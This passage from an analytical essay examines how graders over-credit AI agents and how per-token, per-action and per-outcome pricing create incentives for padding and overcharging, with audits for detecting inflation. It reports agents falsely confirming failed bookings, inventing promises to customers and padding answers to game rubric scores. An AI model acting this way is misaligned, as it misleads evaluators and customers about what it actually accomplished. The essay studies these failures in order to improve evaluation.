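An agent can also mislead a judge when it describes its own work, for example by politely confirming a booking that failed. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tested a judge on simulated customer-service tasks where a program could compare the final database with the correct one. The judge, a small model given only the text of the trajectory, passed 17.3% of failed runs when it used a general-purpose rubric.

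The researchers then improved the rubric automatically, using trajectories whose true outcomes they knew. The new rubric cut the rate of false passes by about a third, to 11.5%. They stress this result because the judge's overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly (p = 0.248). But the two rubrics differed on only three trajectories, all failures that only the new one caught. The drop in false passes rests on those same three cases, so it is no better established than the gain in agreement. Fitting a rubric to real outcomes is still sensible, since it can make the judge less likely to credit a polished confirmation.

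### When a grader has to look at the steps

Despite these weaknesses, a grader still needs to see the trajectory when the steps themselves matter, such as checking eligibility before issuing a refund. An agent that skips the check may issue the same refund and send the same closing message as one that does it.

Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested this with a simulated support desk. A script handled 100 cases correctly, and a program created 300 faulty runs, each by making one change to a correct run. Four of the six types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge given only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

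The same model did far better when it was given the whole trajectory and told to check each step against the written procedure. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs. One such fault was looking up the customer's order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. A grader that only counted tool calls would have given this run full credit, since it had as many calls as the correct one.

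Checking the steps did not replace checking the result. Some faulty runs ended with one of four invented promises to the customer. The judge caught one of these promises every time, but caught the other three in only one of 42 runs. The approach also needs a capable judge, because an 8-billion-parameter model with the same instructions flagged every correct run as faulty.

Strict process rules can also punish harmless variation. Mohammadi later tried a simple program that required a fixed sequence of tool calls. It caught every run that had skipped the refund policy, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that had passed the original checks. An agent trained on such a rule would learn to perform every step, whether or not the case called for it.

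A grader that scores an agent's process can sometimes recognize success without knowing the right answer. In *AgentVidBench* (2026), agents searched through videos to answer questions, and three leading models graded their trajectories. All three gave substantially higher scores to the runs that reached the correct answer, and their scores for individual trajectories agreed closely (correlations of 0.83 to 0.86). Process grading is therefore useful where no reference answer exists, but the scores might not stay accurate if an agent were trained to raise them.

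### Effort as a sign of quality for people

People also tend to take effort as a sign of quality. In *The Effort Heuristic* (2004), Kruger and co-authors found that participants who were told a poem had taken 18 hours to write rated it higher than those who were told it had taken 4. The researchers found similar effects with paintings and a suit of armor.

The armor experiment is the most relevant to AI grading because it also varied how hard it was to judge quality. The supposed effort had more influence when quality was harder to judge. Quality is similarly hard to judge for a grader, human or model, that has no official answer and no access to the final database.

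In 2023, Ziano and others repeated the poem and painting experiments, but not the armor experiment, and reported mixed results, so the effect may be less dependable than the original paper suggests. The method remains useful even if the effect is small, because it changes only the stated effort. Developers could test a judge the same way by showing it the same final report with a short record of the work and with a long one.

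### The conditions that make visible effort pay

An extra paragraph or tool call raises the expected score when

p × w > q × v

Here p is the chance that the addition earns points and w is the number it would earn, while q is the chance that it loses points and v is the number it would lose. In the ankle example, a wrong dose loses no points, so v is zero and any chance of a point is enough. In the RubricHub rubrics, presence criteria carry about ten times as many points as avoidance criteria, so the possible gain from an addition is usually much larger than the possible loss.

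Visible effort is most likely to earn credit when the grader cannot check the result. An official answer, a record of the final database or a check of each claim makes it harder to earn credit through appearance. Without these, p depends on what the grader finds convincing, which may be a citation, a long search history or a confident summary. The right to reject bad work offers little protection to a buyer who cannot recognize it, as with the government's land purchases in *Muschany*.

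How the grader combines points determines whether that credit can make up for a bad result. If each criterion earns points separately, a policy can replace a difficult decision with several easy additions. The incentive to do this is weaker if missing the decision cancels the credit for related items, or if the judge scores the answer as a whole and accounts for what is missing.

A badly designed score does limited harm if a developer only uses it to compare finished answers. A few answers may receive too much credit. But repeatedly training a model against the same score makes padding more common whenever padding raises the score more easily than improving the result does.

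Some steps deserve credit whatever the outcome, such as checking a customer's eligibility before issuing a refund. A developer can reward these without encouraging padding by naming each required step and crediting it once. Rewarding every additional check would again encourage the agent to do more than the job needs.

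## Paying AI providers by the token

Padding raises a model's score during training. When the company that runs the model (the provider) charges by the token, padding also increases its revenue. The provider may have trained the model or may only resell access to it.

### What goes into a bill

Providers charge separately for input and output. Input is everything the model reads, including the customer's question, any documents and the results of tool calls. Output is everything the model writes. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives GPT-6.2 Astra's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same prices for the model of that name. Both companies charge much less for input that the provider has recently processed and stored, which lowers the cost of agents that reread the record of their work at every step.

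Output includes reasoning that the customer may never see. OpenAI hides this reasoning but bills it at the output rate. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, customers receive either a summary of the reasoning or none of it, and pay for the full text either way. In that document's sample usage record, 312 of the 348 output tokens are reasoning. Customers can't check this count without the full text.

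Suppose a customer asks GPT-6.2 Astra a question about a long document, and the model runs five web searches and reads each text once before it answers. The quantities below are invented, but the prices are OpenAI's standard ones.

| Item | Quantity | Price | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and document | 20,000 tokens | $8 per million | $0.16 |
| Text of search results | 30,000 tokens | $8 per million | $0.24 |
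| Web searches | 5 | $10 per thousand | $0.05 |
| Hidden reasoning | 6,000 tokens | $40 per million | $0.24 |
| Visible answer | 500 tokens | $40 per million | $0.02 |
| **Total** | | | **$0.71** |

The visible answer makes up less than 3% of the bill. Doubling its length would add 2 cents, and the customer could see the extra text. Doubling the hidden reasoning would add 24 cents, and the customer would see only a larger number on the bill. One more search that returned 6,000 tokens would add almost 6 cents, even if the model did not use the results.

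Customers can cap output tokens, including reasoning tokens. The cap works like the ceiling price in an hourly contract, but it can stop the model before it answers, in which case the customer still pays for the input and the reasoning. OpenAI therefore recommends leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first, which allows up to $1 of output for an answer that might cost 2 cents. Anthropic's cap applies to each request, so it doesn't limit the total for an agent that makes many requests in one job. Customers can also choose a lower effort setting, which usually reduces reasoning but doesn't guarantee a particular amount.

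### Revenue and training reward are separate

A reseller that bills by the token earns more from a wordy answer, even if the developer trained the model with a penalty on length. A developer that gives its model away earns nothing from extra tokens when other people run it, but it may still have trained the model with a reward that favored longer answers.

A monthly subscription gives the provider a reason to prefer short answers, because extra tokens use computing power and bring in no extra revenue. The incentive is weaker when the plan has a usage limit. More expensive plans typically have higher limits (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*), so a model that uses up the allowance quickly may lead some customers to upgrade.

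A wordy model is weak evidence that its provider is trying to raise bills, because the model may have learned to be wordy from a reward model that scored longer answers higher. Stronger evidence would be a change the provider made after training, without telling customers, that lengthened answers or raised the token count.

### Counting the same text as more tokens

A provider can raise the bill without changing a word of the answer. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, analyze this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work that it cannot fully observe. Here the customer is the principal and the provider is the agent. The provider's profit on an answer is

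profit = price × tokens reported − computing cost × tokens generated − cost of misreporting

The customer sees the text and the reported token count, but not how the model produced the text. The same text can be split into tokens in several ways. In the paper's example, the model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The charge doubles, although the word and the provider's computing cost stay the same. In the terms used for repair shops and taxis, this is overcharging rather than overtreatment, because the provider bills for tokens the model never generated.

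Competition could make the problem worse. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens, and a rival offers the same model for $5 but reports twice as many tokens. Both earn the same revenue from each answer, but the rival looks half as expensive and may attract more customers.

One possible safeguard is to make providers disclose the probability of each token. Many services only let a model choose among fairly likely next tokens, so a strange split would often contain a token the model could not have chosen. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that passes this check is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

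But a dishonest provider can overcharge with any split longer than the true one. The researchers tested a simple search method on 600 prompts. With a small Llama model, it raised the number of billed tokens by up to 11.2% when the service allowed a wide choice of next tokens, and by up to 1.8% and 0.28% under two stricter settings. In many cases the extra revenue exceeded the cost of checking that the false split was plausible. The experiments used a setting that makes word choice unusually varied, which some people prefer for creative writing, so the figures are not typical of ordinary use. A provider that disclosed nothing could even report every character as a separate token.

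### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose removing the incentive to report false token counts instead of trying to detect them. If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens have different prices, the provider gains by reporting the more expensive one, so their proposal requires every split of a text to cost the same.

This requirement almost determines the price. Single characters are tokens in most systems, so a provider could split "Damascus" into its eight letters. If the price of a text is the sum of the prices of its tokens, the word must cost the same as those eight letters combined, however the provider divides it. If every character also has the same price, the only possible pricing rule is a fixed charge per character.

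A provider that switches from charging by the token to charging by the character can keep its average profit margin by multiplying its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. With an average of 0.25, a price of $40 per million tokens becomes $10 per million characters. The margin then varies from one answer to the next. In a test with the small Llama model, a provider that had been earning 20% on every answer would still have made a profit on 92.4% of them. The losses came from text with few characters per token, such as answers to prompts in languages other than English. This gives providers a reason to develop ways of dividing text into fewer tokens, but it might also make them less willing to serve some languages at the standard price.

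The researchers acknowledge that charging by the character does not stop a provider from making the text longer. At $10 per million characters, a 2,000-character answer costs 2 cents, and padding it to 4,000 raises the price to 4 cents. The customer can verify the count and still pay for padding, just as an accurate timesheet can record slow work.

Hidden reasoning is a further problem because customers cannot count characters in text they can't see. A provider could report tokens that don't exist or have the model generate useless ones. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls both practices "token inflation". It proposes audits that use the question, the answer and the reported token count to estimate whether the amount of reasoning is plausible and whether the reasoning contributed to the answer. The second would be much harder for an auditor to establish without the full reasoning.

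### An audit for longer answers

In *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (September 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied providers that report every token correctly but secretly make the model write more. They tested five ways of doing this on four open models, using 500 multiple-choice science questions. Average output rose to between 10 and 720 times its normal length, while average accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points.

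The multiples are so large partly because the normal answers were tiny, averaging 4 to 28 tokens depending on the model. Adding a short explanation could make a four-token answer ten times as long. The experiment doesn't show that a provider could do the same to a two-page report without the customer noticing.

Accuracy fell slightly on average across the five methods, but one raised it from 77.9% to 79.8% and another lowered it to 71.4%. GPT-5.6 judged how natural the answers looked. The method that added the most text passed only 25% of the time, compared with 98.5% for normal answers. Two milder methods passed 97% of the time, so a provider that wanted to avoid notice would probably choose moderate inflation.

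The gain in accuracy also shows that inflation in this study is not always padding. Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed change that increases billable output as inflation, even if the provider made it to improve the answers. That is a reasonable standard for disclosure, since customers should be able to decide whether to pay for the extra work.

A customer cannot detect inflation from length alone without knowing how long the answer would otherwise have been. The audit instead relies on a pattern the researchers call saturation, in which one intervention to lengthen answers makes the model much less likely to stop writing, but a second has little further effect. The auditor sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with a request to set out the reasoning step by step. This request should make the answer much longer under normal service, but add relatively little if the provider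 has already lengthened the answers.

For example, an honest service might answer in 20 tokens, or 200 with the request. A service that inflates its answers might use 300 tokens without the request and 360 with it. The audit scores each question as follows:

- 2 points if the second answer is no longer than the first
- 1 point if it is longer by no more than about 60%
- 0 points if it is longer by more than that

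The auditor asks 20 questions, adds up the three highest scores and flags the service if the total is at least 3. Using only the highest scores helps catch a provider that inflates just some of its answers, but two questions can then be enough for a flag.

Chen and colleagues report an average detection rate of 85.1% with 20 questions and 94.4% with 50. These averages cover every possible share of inflated requests, from none to all, so the chance of catching a provider that inflates, say, one answer in ten would probably be lower.

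False alarms were rare on the open models. The average rate was 0.02% when the model had no standing instructions, 1.83% when it was told to be a helpful assistant and 0.73% when it was told to avoid offensive content. The highest rate was 7.3%, for one model told to be helpful.

### What a flag proves

The researchers then audited 15 services that resell access to OpenAI's models and flagged seven. If the 2% ceiling on the average false-alarm rate held for these services, the audit would flag, on average, fewer than one of 15 honest services. Seven flags would then be strong evidence that something unusual was happening at some of them.

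But the false-alarm rates come from different models. All four services that advertised GPT-4o mini, an older model, scored zero. All seven flags were among the ten services that advertised a GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 model. The newer models may respond less to a request for step-by-step reasoning, even when the reseller has changed nothing. However, services advertising the same model got different scores, so this can't be the whole explanation if all the resellers supplied the advertised models under the same settings. The study did not run the audit on the same models bought directly from OpenAI, which would be a useful check.

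Six of the seven services scored 3 out of 6, the minimum for a flag. The researchers audited each service once, so a repeat might change some of the results.

A flag therefore means that a service reacted to the request as an inflated service would. It doesn't prove that the provider lengthened the answers, or that it did so for money. Chen and colleagues make the same point, and they did not name the services. A customer could reasonably respond to a flag by repeating the audit with more questions or comparing the provider with another. A service that passes might still be overcharging, since the audit does not test for false token counts or hidden reasoning.

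Other evidence suggests that resellers deserve scrutiny. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier audit of companies that route requests to several models. The audit found bills off by as much as 62.8% and cases where the company had secretly substituted a different model.

### Paying for agents by the case

An agent can use very different amounts of text on the same job, so its token bill is hard to predict. Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) puts the variation between runs of the same task at up to 30-fold. It also quotes advice from the research firm Gartner to compare models by cost per successful task instead of price per token. For example, an agent that costs 30 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 60 cents per success, while one that costs 45 cents per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time costs 50 cents per success. This comparison assumes that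 failed attempts do no other harm.

Some platforms that run agents charge for each action. Agentic AI Foundation's *Per-Action Pricing Is Especially Bad for AI Agents* argues that customers cannot predict these bills either, because the agent's software controls when to retry a step, save its progress or call a tool.

Other sellers now charge for results. Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026) reports that Salesforce sells its Agentforce product by credits, conversations, users and resolved cases. OpenAI has begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as handling a customer-support request, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which only 23%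 of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier.

The unit that the seller bills determines which kind of padding pays:

| Billing unit | Seller's gain from unnecessary tokens | How the seller could still inflate the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Price of each token minus its computing cost | Longer reasoning and answers |
| Action | None, unless they lead to more actions | More tool calls and retries |
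| Conversation | None, and the seller bears the computing cost | Spreading one problem over several conversations |
| Resolved case | None, and the seller bears the computing cost | Counting doubtful cases as resolved |

The software company Intercom took on this computing cost when it priced its support agent, Fin, at $0.99 per resolved case. Rike and Buchanan report that Intercom expected each case to cost $1.21, a loss of 22 cents. Unnecessary tokens would have increased that loss, so the pricing gave Intercom a strong reason to cut waste. Fin later became profitable.

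As with other fixed prices, the buyer then has to define the result. Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, reports that Zendesk, Salesforce and HubSpot all charge by outcome but define an outcome differently. Disputes are most likely when the customer's silence could mean several things. Suppose someone asks a support agent about a missing refund, receives instructions and closes the chat. The instructions may have worked, or the person may have given up or called the company instead.

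Suppose a company has 1,000 such conversations in a month. In 600 the customer confirms the problem is solved, in 250 the customer stops replying, and in 150 a human employee takes over. At $0.99 per case, the bill is $594 if only confirmed solutions count and $841.50 if silence counts as well. If the seller's own system decides which cases count, the seller is grading work it gets paid for. A model that reads only the conversation may also mistake a polite closing message for a solution, as in the earlier tests of customer-service agents.

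Confirmation that the refund arrived would be better evidence. The contract could also cancel the charge if the customer returns with the same problem within a week, though the two sides might disagree about whether it was the same problem. If the seller earns nothing when a human takes over, payment by the case also gives the seller a reason to keep a difficult customer talking to the agent, even when the agent is unlikely to help.

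### Employees who competed to use more tokens

Buyers themselves sometimes reward token use. Amazon ranked its employees on an internal leaderboard by how much they used AI tools. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in May that some employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to raise their rank. It was unclear whether a high rank brought anything more than approval. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough.

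Amazon later shut down the leaderboard. The company said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging employees to use AI, but several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and wasteful spending. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." These accounts come largely from employees and don't measure how many of the tokens were wasted.

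In this case the padding came from employees, not the seller. People who use a tool every day are well placed to notice when it does unnecessary work, much like the officials who supervise hourly contractors, but the leaderboard gave these employees a reason to create that work.
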